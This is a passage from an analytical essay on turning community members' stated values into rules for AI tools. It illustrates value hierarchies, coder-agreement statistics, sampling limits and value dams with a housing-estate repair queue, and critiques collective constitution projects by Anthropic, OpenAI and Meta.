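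I think this reply succeeds against part of the objection.

It works for departures, as long as the consultant says which population she is describing and doesn't present the result as the view of everyone the forum has ever affected. It works less well for moderators. On Bicchieri's account, a norm exists only if members believe that enough other people think they ought to follow the rule. If members avoid a topic only because one moderator deletes it, they are complying with his rule and may share no norm. Patrobot's victims had even less reason to see a norm in what happened to them. The consultant can tell the difference by seeing what members do when the moderator is away for a fortnight, or by having them play the matching game with instructions to ignore what the moderator would allow.

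Interviews can also mislead, which is a reason to use both kinds of evidence. People may give a stranger an answer that makes them look generous, but this can't change what the caretaker wrote in a notebook five years ago. The notebook may reflect the caretaker's favourites or a shortage of parts, which have little influence on what tenants say in an interview. Because the two sources have such different faults, agreement between them is much stronger evidence than a second round of interviews.

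When tenants' answers don't match their conduct, the consultant shouldn't automatically go by the conduct. If tenants say that newborns come first but the notebooks show that families with babies usually waited their turn, the tenants may be flattering themselves, or nobody may have told the caretaker about the babies. The consultant should find out which before she writes a rule, because the tool will have information about which families have babies.

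## From what people say to rules for a system

When the consultant writes a rule, she has to include things that no tenant told her. Premise 4 is that she can do this without changing what the tenants meant.

### The values hierarchy

Designers often take this step with a values hierarchy, a tool that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed in 2013. It has values at the top, such as care for people who can't look after themselves, then norms, then design requirements that an engineer can build to. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, describe these norms as properties or capabilities that the technology should have. A designer can write them alone, whereas social norms, the kind Bicchieri describes, depend on what tenants expect of each other, so "design norm" is a safer name for the middle level.

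Reading down the hierarchy, each entry specifies the one above, which means that it states what the higher entry demands in this particular setting. Reading up, each entry is there for the sake of the one above. Van de Poel notes that designers can also build the hierarchy from the bottom, by asking of each requirement what they want it for the sake of. Aizenberg and van den Hoven list four relations that "for the sake of" can cover, and the repair queue has examples of each:

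1. A means: the plumber goes to the Reids first so that their baby is warm.
2. A goal that contributes to a larger one: the crew aims to fix every heating fault within a day, which helps to keep babies warm.
3. Something that makes the goal possible without directly contributing to it: the office keeps a register of births, which warms nobody.
4. Removing an obstacle: tenants can report a fault without a password.

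It helps to know which relation applies. If tenants object to the register, the consultant can look for another way to learn about babies and still give them priority.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven point out that neither direction is a matter of deduction. In their example, stakeholders take privacy to require informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. Consent then becomes an opt-in, and confidentiality becomes encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. These three norms might be insufficient or irrelevant in another setting, and people can dispute them even in this one.

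The value itself may also be ambiguous. Van de Poel describes three conceptions of privacy, and each would change the repair tool differently. If privacy means secrecy, the tool should collect no dates of birth, or delete them quickly. If it means control, parents should decide whether to tell the tool about a baby. If it means that information goes only where people find it fitting, the office may know about the baby but must not tell the landlord. A tenant who says "that's private" could mean any of these. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) argue in *Design for values and conceptual engineering* that people often overlook how much the requirements depend on the conception.

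### One remark, two rules

The tenant's remark that you can't leave a baby in a cold flat led the consultant to one requirement, but it could as easily have led her to another:

| Level | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Care for people who can't look after themselves | Care for people who can't look after themselves |
| Design norm | Households with a baby get their heating repaired first | No baby spends a night in an unheated flat |
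| Requirement | From October to March, the tool moves a heating fault up the queue if a child under two lives there | The office lends the family an electric heater the same day, and the tool keeps to the order of report |

Suppose Sam's heating failed on Monday and the Reids' failed on Thursday, and the plumber has time for one flat. Under the first requirement, the plumber goes to the Reids. Under the second, he goes to Sam and the Reids get a heater. The office can't follow both requirements, but the consultant could defend either by pointing to the same sentence in the transcript.

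She could go back and ask the tenant whether the Reids should still go first once they have a heater. His answer would probably rule out one version, but it would leave other questions open, such as who pays for the electricity and whether a three-year-old counts as a baby. At some point she has to stop asking and choose.

So premise 4 is false if it means that the tenants' answers determine the rule. A weaker version may still be true, that the details she adds rarely change who gets the plumber. She can test this on last winter's requests. Suppose 30 of the 200 heating faults were in flats with a child under two, and 12 were in flats where the youngest child was between two and five. Raising the age limit from two to five would affect those 12 families and the people they would move ahead of. Giving families heaters instead of priority could affect all 30 families with a baby, so she should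 take that choice to the members first.

### The wildfire map

Hosseini and colleagues did this kind of mapping with real answers for their proposed wildfire-risk app in Los Angeles County. Seven of the 30 residents answered a survey during a 90-minute online town hall, and the other 23 answered it after watching a recording of the presentation. There was no risk model to try, so they all looked at eight mock-up screens with an invented score of 72 out of 100.

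The result was the AI Value Map, a table with nine "value dimensions", such as preparedness, fairness across neighbourhoods and privacy boundaries. For each dimension, the table lists the evidence from participants, the design requirements the team drew from that evidence, and what might go wrong if developers ignored those requirements.

Participants' remarks about insurance, for example, could support conflicting requirements. Of the 28 people who answered a question about their concerns, 18 chose privacy or data security, and one participant worried about the app selling information to insurers. Others hoped that a record of their home's condition would help them keep their cover. The team chose a reasonable compromise, keeping the app separate from insurers by default but letting residents export their own records. However, once residents can export a record, an insurer can demand it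 as a condition of renewal. A team that gave more weight to the worry about insurers might require that the app never produce a report residents could hand over.

A map like this lets readers trace each requirement back to the evidence for it and dispute the steps in between. The fairness dimension shows why this is useful. At the town hall, the researchers asked whether they had missed anything that affects wildfire risk, and participants mentioned wind, vacant lots and eucalyptus trees. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that participants linked fairness to whether the tool considered local conditions. But a person who points out that eucalyptus burns fiercely may only want an accurate score. If the team had filed the remark under accuracy, they might have required the tool to recognise tree species. Because they filed it under fairness, they instead required the tool to explain which conditions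 count and developers to test the tool in different neighbourhoods.

The map has 26 requirements. If each independently had a 90% chance of matching what residents meant, we would expect two or three to be wrong. Tracing each requirement back to a remark makes errors easier to find, but it shows only that the analyst had a reason for the requirement, not that the requirement is right. Another analyst might have had an equally good reason for a different requirement, and the map doesn't list those alternatives. The first author coded the comments and the research team wrote the requirements, so until residents have seen them, the map is evidence of how the team understood the residents. The team plans to refine the requirements with residents later.

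The rules can also be traced back only to the people who took part. Three of the 30 participants lived in Pasadena, and none lived in Altadena or Pacific Palisades, although the fires in those two communities prompted the study.

### Agreement between coders

Researchers often check their analysis by comparing coders, who read the transcripts and label remarks using a codebook that defines each label, or code. If two coders work separately on the same remarks and mostly agree, the coding is at least consistent.

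The percentage of agreement can mislead, because two people who applied a code at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. Here are two codes that two coders might apply to 100 remarks:

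| | Common code | Rare code |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders apply it | 40 | 5 |
| Only the first applies it | 10 | 5 |
| Only the second applies it | 10 | 5 |
| Neither applies it | 40 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each coder applies the common code to half of the remarks, so they would agree 50% of the time by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50). Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. Each coder applies the rare code to 10% of the remarks, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.44.

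So the code with the higher percentage of agreement has the lower kappa. Most of the agreement on the rare code comes from remarks that neither coder marked. Of the 15 remarks that at least one coder marked, both marked only five. On the estate, a rare code might be "afraid of revealing who lives here", which perhaps only subletters would mention. Reporting 90% agreement would hide how little the coders agreed on which remarks expressed that fear.

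Even a perfect kappa would be little evidence for premise 4, because both coders use the same codebook. If the codebook has a code for protecting infants but none for keeping flats warm, both coders will file the remark about the cold baby under infants, because whoever wrote the codebook had already made that choice. Kappa mainly reflects how clear the definitions are and how carefully the coders read.

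Discussion between coders can hide even more. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) used a common procedure to analyse survey comments. Researchers double-coded a sample of 38, met to resolve disagreements, agreed on one set of themes and coded the rest individually. The procedure is efficient, but the disagreements they resolved were the best evidence of how much the themes depended on the analyst.

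For a better test, the consultant could give her transcripts, without her codebook, to a second team and have it write its own requirements. She should then compare how the two sets of requirements rank last winter's repairs, since the teams may use different names for the same idea. Suppose half of competent teams would take the heating remarks to be about infants and half would take them to be about warmth. Two teams picked at random would choose the same reading only half the time, even if coders within each team agreed 95% of the time.

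The second team should also differ from the first in its moral outlook. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) concludes that theories of ethics encourage different perspectives on the same technology. A team that thinks mainly about consequences may favour the heaters, while one that thinks mainly about duties may ask what the office owes a man who has already waited four days.

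### Mapping by language model

A language model can process far more comments than a research team can. Bell and colleagues developed Grounded Constitutional AI, which turns people's comments into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. They used two kinds of comments. Some were the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot response to another. The rest were survey answers about the principles AI should follow in general. The method has four main steps:

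1. A language model rewrites each comment as one or more general principles.
2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The model summarises the most typical principles in each group.
4. The method scores the summaries and keeps the best. For principles from people's reasons, the score depends on how well they predict which responses people preferred. For the survey answers, it depends on how tightly the group clusters, as a rough sign of consensus.

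Bell and colleagues collected reasons because choices alone can support several principles. In one of their examples, a user complains of having "a flurk in my glooben". One response asks the user to rephrase the problem in English. The other, longer response asks what the two words mean. An annotator preferred the longer one because the first seemed snarky and dismissive. From the choice alone, an analyst might infer that people like detail.

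To evaluate the method, Bell and colleagues surveyed 101 people. They showed 51 of them two constitutions of ten principles each, one from the new method and one from an older method that infers principles from choices alone. Of these 51, 41 preferred the new method's constitution for their own use, and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the United States. The other 50 rated principles one at a time, and their ratings did not favor the new method. The only clear difference was that they rated the older method's principles slightly higher on fairness.

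The most likely explanation is that the older constitution never mentioned harm or bias. Nearly all its principles were about giving clear, detailed and relevant answers. People can notice such a gap when they see the whole list, but not when they see a single principle about paragraphs. The consultant should therefore show tenants the complete set of requirements, since tenants who review them one at a time could approve every one without noticing that the rule about shouting is missing.

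This is weak evidence that the new method is faithful to what people said. Bell and colleagues recruited the 101 respondents separately from the people whose comments went into the constitutions, so the survey shows only which list the respondents liked. Asking the original commenters whether the principles match what they meant would be a more direct test. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well, and they call theirs a candidate that stakeholders should discuss and ratify before anyone uses it.

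The summaries also lose detail because the model is instructed to leave out the context. One of the resulting principles is to be friendly, kind and respectful. The tenants' remarks about cold babies might similarly become "prioritise vulnerable residents", which almost everyone would accept but which wouldn't help the plumber decide where to go.

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower task. They used a language model to turn 185 guidelines into statements of what "the assistant should" do, and then into instructions of the form "choose the response that...". They left out one set of public principles from an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, because its researchers had modified what the public wrote. When they checked the model's versions by hand, 88.5% needed no correction. That is fairly good, but the guidelines were already short, general rules.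 A tenant's remark is much further from a rule, so the model would have more chances to change its meaning.

Even a faithful translation can go wrong because of its wording. Kyrychenko and colleagues had a small language model choose between pairs of responses according to each principle, then compared its choices with people's. Positive wording ("most reliable") raised the odds of a match by 27% compared with negative wording ("least unreliable"). For example, if the model matched people's choices 55% of the time with negative wording, it would match them about 61% of the time with positive wording.

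When they trained models on a constitution, the pattern seemed to reverse. Eight of the ten principles on which one trained model improved most over an untrained one were worded negatively, while eight of the ten on which it did worst were worded positively. This may have little to do with wording, because the positive principles also tended to be more abstract, such as putting humanity first. The models were also small and are now old. Still, tenants might regard "keep babies warm" and "don't leave babies cold" as the same rule, and an engineer would have to check that the tool behaves the same way with either wording.

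### What people want and what they expect a rule to do

The consultant could avoid some of this translation by showing tenants draft rules and asking them to vote. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chain of Alignment* that such votes mix what people want to happen with what they predict the rule will do. They call this normative-empirical conflation. In their example, Alice judges a chatbot's replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, so she prefers the replies she thinks will help. But she isn't a doctor, and if she is wrong, her choices are a poor guide to what she wants.

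In a simplified form of their model, a person's support for a rule depends on how much they want each objective (its weight), multiplied by how much they think the rule changes the chance of achieving it. Suppose two tenants both want no baby to spend a night without heating (weight 3) and nobody to wait more than a week (weight 2).

The first tenant thinks that priority for newborns would raise the chance of achieving the first objective by 30 percentage points and lower the chance of achieving the second by 10:

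3 × 0.30 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.70

The second thinks that people will invent babies and clog the queue, so the first chance would rise by only 5 points and the second would fall by 40:

3 × 0.05 − 2 × 0.40 = −0.65

They vote on opposite sides even though they want the same things. If the consultant reports that they disagree about whether newborns matter, she will have misunderstood both of them.

Konya and colleagues ask the public for objectives and have experts write the rules. They tried this for three kinds of conversation about mental health, with around 600 members of the American public and seven mental health experts for each. One objective was for the user to avoid impulsive actions. A matching rule was that the chatbot shouldn't give unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling someone to leave their partner.

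Between 96% and 98% of the public supported each set of objectives, compared with 76% for a mental health policy from an earlier project that used a similar process. Konya and colleagues suspect that separating wishes from predictions made the difference. That may be part of the reason, but their process also selected for agreement. They built the objectives from statements that had support across many groups, and kept only those that more than 75% of people supported in a vote. The objectives are also vague enough that few people would oppose them. For example, nearly every tenant would vote to keep babies warm, but the association would still have to choose between the plumber and the heater.

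Letting experts make that choice could also leave them making decisions that aren't technical. A heating engineer can predict how warm a borrowed heater will keep a flat, but she has no special knowledge of how many extra days Sam should wait to make a baby's room two degrees warmer. Konya and colleagues partly address this by also having their public rank the objectives, but a ranking doesn't show how much of one objective people would give up for another.

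The approach also suits some parts of the recovery claim better than others. If tenants already expect each other to give up their places to a newborn, their norm is a rule. An expert who replaced that rule with an objective, and then found that heaters achieve the objective more cheaply, might improve life on the estate, but she would no longer be reporting the tenants' norm. Asking about objectives first seems much more sensible where the members have no norm yet, as with the register of births.

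The consultant can also separate wishes from predictions without leaving the rules to experts. If a tenant opposes priority for newborns because he thinks people will lie about having one, she can ask whether he would still object if the office checked and found only two false claims all winter. If not, he and the rule's supporters disagree about what will happen, and a trial could settle it. If he would still object, he probably opposes the rule itself, and she should record that as his view.

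## Communities too large to interview

Suppose the landlord owns 50 estates like this one, with 20,000 households in total, and wants one repair tool for all of them. Interviewing every household for an hour would take the consultant more than ten years. She will have to pick some households, ask each of them less, and condense many short answers. Any of these steps can undermine the recovery claim, even if her methods worked perfectly on 15 tenants.

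### Three ways to choose people

She could pick tenants for what they are likely to know, such as two subletters, a retired caretaker and someone with a new baby. This is called purposive sampling. It can show which views exist and what reasons people give for them, but not how common each view is. If four of the 15 tenants she picks object to a register of births, she knows the objection exists, but the share of all tenants who object could be 5% or 60%.

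Random selection gives every household a known chance of being asked, so the answers can be used to estimate the views of the whole community. In a sample of 1,000 households, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and the margin would be much the same for a whole country. That margin doesn't cover the error that arises when people refuse to take part. Suppose tenants are evenly split on the register, but 12% of its supporters agree to take part and only 7% of its opponents do, because opponents dislike giving the landlord information. Then 63% of her sample will support the register, which is 13 points too high. She can weight the answers, counting under-represented groups more heavily, but weighting by age and sex helps only if age and sex explain who refused.

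With open online participation, she posts a link and anyone can answer. This is a good way to collect ideas she would never have thought of. The percentages mean little, though, because half the replies might come from one block's group chat. Even with 5,000 replies, she wouldn't know what the other 15,000 households think.

Many large surveys use a company that selects people from a panel of volunteers so that the sample matches the population on a few traits. This is better than an open link but weaker than random selection, because people who join panels may differ from everyone else in ways the company doesn't record.

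### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to have the public write a chatbot's principles. Anthropic ran it in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but its data didn't allow matching on race. The team also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this screen had produced poor data. The screening probably removed more indirect stakeholders than direct ones.

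Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's short statements. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. (That is about 38 votes each, although the paper gives an average of 34. Its two opinion groups add up to 1,094 people, so the number of voters may have been higher than 1,002.)

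The researchers then did a lot of condensing:

1. They removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.
2. They ranked these by a score that rewards agreement across opinion groups, and took the highest until they had 95 distinct ideas.
3. Three people separately merged similar statements and then settled their differences.
4. They reworded each result as an instruction to the model, beginning "Choose the response that".

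Each step was sensible for training a model, but each also moved the text away from what people had said. For example, the team treated the idea that the AI should report illegal activity as irrelevant because the model had no means of doing so, though some participants may still have wanted it. The team kept 95 ideas to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which made the two easier to compare. But the cut-off score was 0.723, close to the median of 0.70, so a slightly shorter or longer company constitution would probably have changed which of the public's ideas were included.

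Merging participants' statements produced sentences that nobody had voted on. One participant wanted "thoughtful and truthful answers", another wanted help "in an honest manner", and the merged version asked for all three qualities. The rewording can also change a statement's meaning. "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response, which a model can follow even when every available response is rude.

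The public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped by roughly half. The public's put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. The overlap figure is uncertain because Huang and colleagues compared the principles using one- or two-word labels, and broad labels make matches more likely. They had also started the voting with 21 statements of their own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution, though they think these made little difference among the 275 statements.

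To see whether the constitution affected behaviour, the team trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used. Their scores on language and maths tests were within half a point of each other. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. The models differed slightly on harm, by a margin equivalent to one winning 53% of comparisons, but it is unclear which did better because the paper labels the scale "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

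On questions from opinion polls, the public's model gave answers that were less like Americans' own, by two to three points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. That may be what the public wanted, since people who ask a chatbot to be impartial presumably don't want it to repeat their politics. A model can therefore follow a community's norms for AI even when its answers are less like the community's own.

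None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. In 2025, Kyrychenko and colleagues noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a given principle. The model was an experiment, but the exercise did influence a product. Anthropic chose one idea from it, a principle on accessibility for people with disabilities, and added it to the constitution for Claude 3, released in March 2024.

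### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's Model Spec, its equivalent of a constitution, is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Participants saw 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible responses to each and explained their rankings, rather than proposing rules. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time.

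This is weaker support for the Model Spec than it sounds. If the figure counts pairs of responses, guessing would score 50%. OpenAI says the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had already learned about people's preferences, and would have appeared even with a rather different Model Spec.

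Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning it into proposed changes. In the first, a language model wrote the proposals and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to participants'. In the second, a researcher read the answers and wrote the proposals, and a language model checked whether participants' stated reasons supported them. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, such as how participants would want a chatbot to handle indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read answers from a million people.

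OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing some and rejecting others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified the guidance on political content but did not adopt requests for tailored political material or erotica. Its caution was reasonable, since participants ranked responses to one prompt at a time and had no reason to think about issues such as mass political persuasion. But OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether the new wording matched what they had meant.

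The survey therefore changed the Model Spec, which OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company lists collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms it is investing in, but the public has no vote. In August, *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) still described such documents as mainly the work of company employees, with some outside consultation.

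### Before and after a weekend of discussion

Participants in these two projects had little or no chance to discuss the questions with each other. In deliberative polling, organisers survey a sample of the public, give them briefing materials and time for discussion, and then survey them again.

Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a community forum in October 2023 with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Over a weekend, participants met by video in groups of about ten to discuss 38 proposals about chatbots, each with arguments for and against. They also questioned panels of experts. A control group of another 1,108 people filled in the same two surveys as the participants but did not take part in the forum.

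| Country | Participants | Say AI has a positive impact (before → after) | Have used ChatGPT or similar (before → after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 77.6% → 81.7% | 62.0% → 74.3% |
| Germany | 402 | 56.4% → 61.0% | 61.7% → 69.0% |
| Spain | 414 | 65.8% → 74.6% | 64.2% → 73.6% |
| United States | 393 | 49.8% → 54.4% | 59.5% → 71.3% |

Most of the shifts in opinion are small, but in the United States an even split became a majority. The answer to whether most Americans think well of AI therefore depends on which of the two surveys one quotes. With 393 people, either figure could easily be off by five points.

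Chang and colleagues say that their weighted results generalise to each country's population. I doubt this, because the polling company YouGov interviewed over 16,000 people from its volunteer panels, and only about 9% of them took part. People who will give up a weekend to talk about chatbots are probably keener on them than most. In May 2023, the Pew Research Center reported that few Americans had tried ChatGPT, but five months later about 60% of the American participants had used it or something similar. Chatbots were spreading quickly, but five months seems too short to explain such a large difference.

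The control group helps to show that the discussions, rather than the news that autumn, changed people's opinions. The comparison is imperfect because 74% of the control group completed the second survey but only 39% of those invited to the discussions took part.

A year later, Meta and Stanford held another forum, this time on AI agents, with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants wanted to choose whether an agent remembers them rather than have memory on by default. They were also more willing to let an agent help with someone's relationships if the other person knew about it. After discussion, fewer people agreed that AI will make people feel less lonely, whereas in 2023 agreement with a similar statement had risen in all four countries. The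 reason for the difference is unclear because the two forums covered different countries and technology, but discussion evidently doesn't always make people more hopeful about AI.

### A better report or a new norm?

Suppose the landlord invites 1,000 of the 20,000 households to a similar weekend, and support for the register of births rises from 40% to 70%. The consultant has to decide which figure to report.

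One answer is that the 70% figure better represents the tenants' views. Many tenants had never thought about the register before the first survey, so their answers were partly noise. Some opposed it because they thought the neighbours could read it. When they learned that only the office could, they changed their answer, though they still cared about the same things. James Fishkin, who directs the Stanford lab, takes this kind of view in Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, where he says the 2023 forum revealed the public's "considered judgments".

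The other answer is that the weekend created a view that the wider public doesn't hold. The 19,000 households that stayed at home have heard none of the arguments. If their support is still 40%, support across all the estates is now 41.5%. They also still expect their neighbours to object, and a social norm depends on such expectations. The forum may have made participants less typical, as in the United States, where the share of participants who had used a chatbot rose by 12 points. Different briefing materials might have moved participants in another direction.

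I think the first answer is right about people's values and the second is right about the community's norms. A weekend of discussion can help a tenant understand her own values better, but it can't change what the other 19,000 households expect. So the 40% is better evidence of what tenants currently think, and the 70% is a forecast of what they might think if they all had the same discussion. Neither figure measures the norm directly, so the consultant should ask participants at the end what they think the absent tenants would say. If most reply "they'd hate it", the participants don't believe their new view is the norm yet.

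She could test the forecast by sending the arguments and the result to some of the other households and surveying them a month later. Meanwhile, she can put more trust in opinions that didn't change, since she doesn't have to choose between the two surveys for those. Chang and colleagues point out that participants kept some of their views after hearing all the counterarguments.

### One community in a national sample

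The tenants' estate has 400 of the landlord's 20,000 households, or 2%. A random sample of 1,000 of the landlord's households would include about 20 from the estate. The same arithmetic applies to any community that makes up 2% of a country.

Twenty people can't support much of a conclusion. If they split evenly, the margin of error is about 22 points either way.

She would get even less from the actual projects. In Collective Constitutional AI, each person voted on only a fraction of the statements, so a 2% community would have cast about three votes per statement. Meta's American sample of 393 would have included about eight of its members. If they were spread at random over some 40 discussion groups, most would have been the only member of their community in their group, with nobody to confirm or dispute their account of its norms.

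The overall result also would not reveal that a small community disagreed. Suppose a community makes up 2% of the population, and all of its members reject a rule that 70% of everyone else supports. Overall support is then 68.6%, which nobody could distinguish from 70% in a sample of 1,000. Even if overall support were 98%, all the opponents could belong to that community. Overall support would have to reach 99% to guarantee that at least half of the community supports the rule.

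Huang and colleagues did not break down their results by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. That was probably wise, since the smaller groups had so few people. As a result, though, a community can't tell from the published analysis whether its members agreed with the constitution.

A national figure is still a reasonable first guess if communities mostly resemble each other. But people usually most want to know about a specific community when they suspect that it differs, and the national figure is least useful then. The remedy is to sample the community directly. The consultant needs about 100 households from the estate to get the margin of error down to ten points. She can draw them from the association's own register, whereas a random survey across all 50 estates would need 5,000 households to include that many from hers.

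For a scattered group, such as people who share a religion or a country of birth, there may be no register from which to draw a sample. Even if a researcher surveyed 100 of them, they might have no dealings with each other, and an accurate average of their opinions would then not be a norm. For a landlord's AI tool, the researcher could ask a few short questions on every estate, including one about what the neighbours expect, and hold long interviews only on estates where the answers look different.

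## Communities that disagree

Suppose the consultant surveys all 400 households, everyone answers carefully, and the answers still conflict. She can't resolve the conflict by surveying more tenants. The tenants may share one norm but apply it differently, or they may have no single norm.

In VSD, a value tension is a conflict between values over a design choice. Friedman and colleagues note that these tensions can arise within one person, between people, and between groups or whole societies, and that the balance can shift over time. What the conflict is about matters more for the recovery claim than who is in conflict.

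### What the tenants disagree about

1. Tenants may share a norm but apply it differently. They all expect dangerous faults to come first, but when the lift breaks, people on the sixth floor call it dangerous and people on the ground floor call it a nuisance.
2. They may share values but rank them differently. They all care about danger and about long waits, but some would start with a loose socket reported today and others with a dripping ceiling reported three weeks ago.
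3. They may hold opposed norms. Half the estate expects households behind on rent to wait, and thinks badly of a debtor who pushes ahead. The other half expects nobody to mention rent when a boiler breaks, and thinks badly of anyone who does.

The disagreement about the lift is the only one with a single norm to recover. The consultant can check this by supplying facts. If she tells the ground-floor tenants that a man upstairs needs the lift to get to dialysis, and most of them change their answer, they had the same norm all along and lacked a piece of information. However, people who share a norm may agree on little more than its wording. For example, tenants may all say that danger comes first but disagree about whether half of last winter's faults were dangerous.

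Both sides already know the facts about the socket and the ceiling. The consultant can still recover some limits, since nobody would put a dripping tap before a gas leak, but the estate has no agreed ranking for the cases in between. On the rent, she may be able to recover two norms, one for each half, if the members of each half really expect one another to follow it. She shouldn't average the two, because a rule that debtors wait half as long as one side wants would match nobody's norm.

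The matching game, in which people earn money by predicting each other's ratings, can help distinguish mild disagreement from opposed norms, but the matching rate alone isn't enough. Two players drawn at random match about half the time whether the group is split evenly between "very appropriate" and "somewhat appropriate" or between "very appropriate" and "very inappropriate". So researchers have to look at which ratings people chose, then have each half play separately. If matching rises well above 50% within each half, each half probably has its own norm.

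### Value dams and flows

VSD has a method, called value dams and flows, for choosing a design when stakeholders disagree. Miller, Friedman and colleagues introduced it in *Value Tensions in Design* (2007), a study of groupware (software that colleagues use to share work) at a large software company. The system stored knowledge and code, and it raised concerns about privacy, anonymity and reputation. These concerns can easily conflict, as when a programmer wants her name on a clever answer but not on a basic question.

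The team first removes any options that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to (the dams). It then favours the remaining options that many people find appealing (the flows). At the software company, the team used the results to choose the system's features and the policy for its use. The University of Washington's *Integrating Technical with Other Investigations*, a handout for a course on value sensitive design, adds that the researchers evaluated the system once it was in use.

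The method lets a small minority block an option because it assumes that a strong objection matters more than mild approval. That assumption is often reasonable. Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010), in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, asked people with implanted heart devices about ways to stop strangers from tampering with the devices by radio. One idea, which computer security experts had often suggested, was to tattoo a password on the patient's skin, but several patients associated tattoos with concentration camps. Even if most patients had mildly liked the idea, that would have been a poor reason to impose it on those patients.

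Suppose the repair tool could ask tenants to photograph a fault so that the plumber brings the right part. Most tenants like the idea, but 12% strongly object to photographs of their homes. The association would drop the feature if the threshold for a dam were 10%, but go ahead with it if the threshold were 15%, and the method provides no way to decide which threshold is right. Friedman and colleagues call the choice of threshold an open research question and report that studies so far have used a rule of thumb of about 7–10%.

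Setting the threshold means deciding how far a few people's strong objections should outweigh many people's convenience. The members should set it themselves before they see the results, so that nobody can choose the outcome by choosing the threshold. Sampling makes the result less certain. If the consultant asked 100 households at random instead of all 400, then about one time in five she would find fewer than ten objectors, and the photographs would be allowed even with a 10% threshold.

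The method also tends to treat leaving a feature out as harmless. A tenant who speaks little English may depend on photographs, because she can't describe a faulty valve in writing. If 14% strongly object to a tool without photographs and 12% strongly object to one with them, a 10% threshold blocks both.

Denning and colleagues ran into a similar problem. They interviewed 13 patients about eight designs, and 11 gave answers that the team could use to compare them. Nobody liked three of the designs. These are the results for the other five:

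| Design | Liked | Disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Wristband that blocks strangers, warns of magnets and calls for help | 5 | 3 |
| Implant that opens access when it detects an emergency | 3 | 2 |
| Reader that medical staff hold against the patient | 3 | 0 |
| Password tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light | 2 | 3 |
| Visible password tattoo | 1 | 6 |

Two patients out of 11 is 18%, so a 10% threshold for dislike would block every design except the reader, which only three patients liked. Dislike is weaker than strong objection, so a test that counted only strong objections might block fewer. The team instead looked for a set of designs that would together suit more people. The reader and the wristband gave seven of the 11 at least one design they liked. Adding the ultraviolet tattoo raised this to nine, because the two patients who liked it liked neither of the others. The tattoo was a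 sensible addition even though more patients disliked it than liked it, since nobody else would have to use it.

Photographs could work the same way. Tenants who object could describe the fault in words without losing their place in the queue. But the approach can't settle who goes first, because the tenants share one plumber and so need a single queue.

In neither case has the consultant found a norm about photographs. A feature can get past the dams when tenants have no expectations of each other about it, and a dam can block something that most tenants regard as normal. The method finds designs that few people will hate, which is useful but different from finding norms.

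### A vote that goes in circles

If members rank the same values differently, it may seem natural to take a vote and treat the result as the estate's ranking. Sometimes there isn't one. Suppose three equal blocs rank hazard, waiting time and cost (repairs that will get more expensive if left):

| Bloc | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hazard | Waiting time | Cost |
| B | Waiting time | Cost | Hazard |
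| C | Cost | Hazard | Waiting time |

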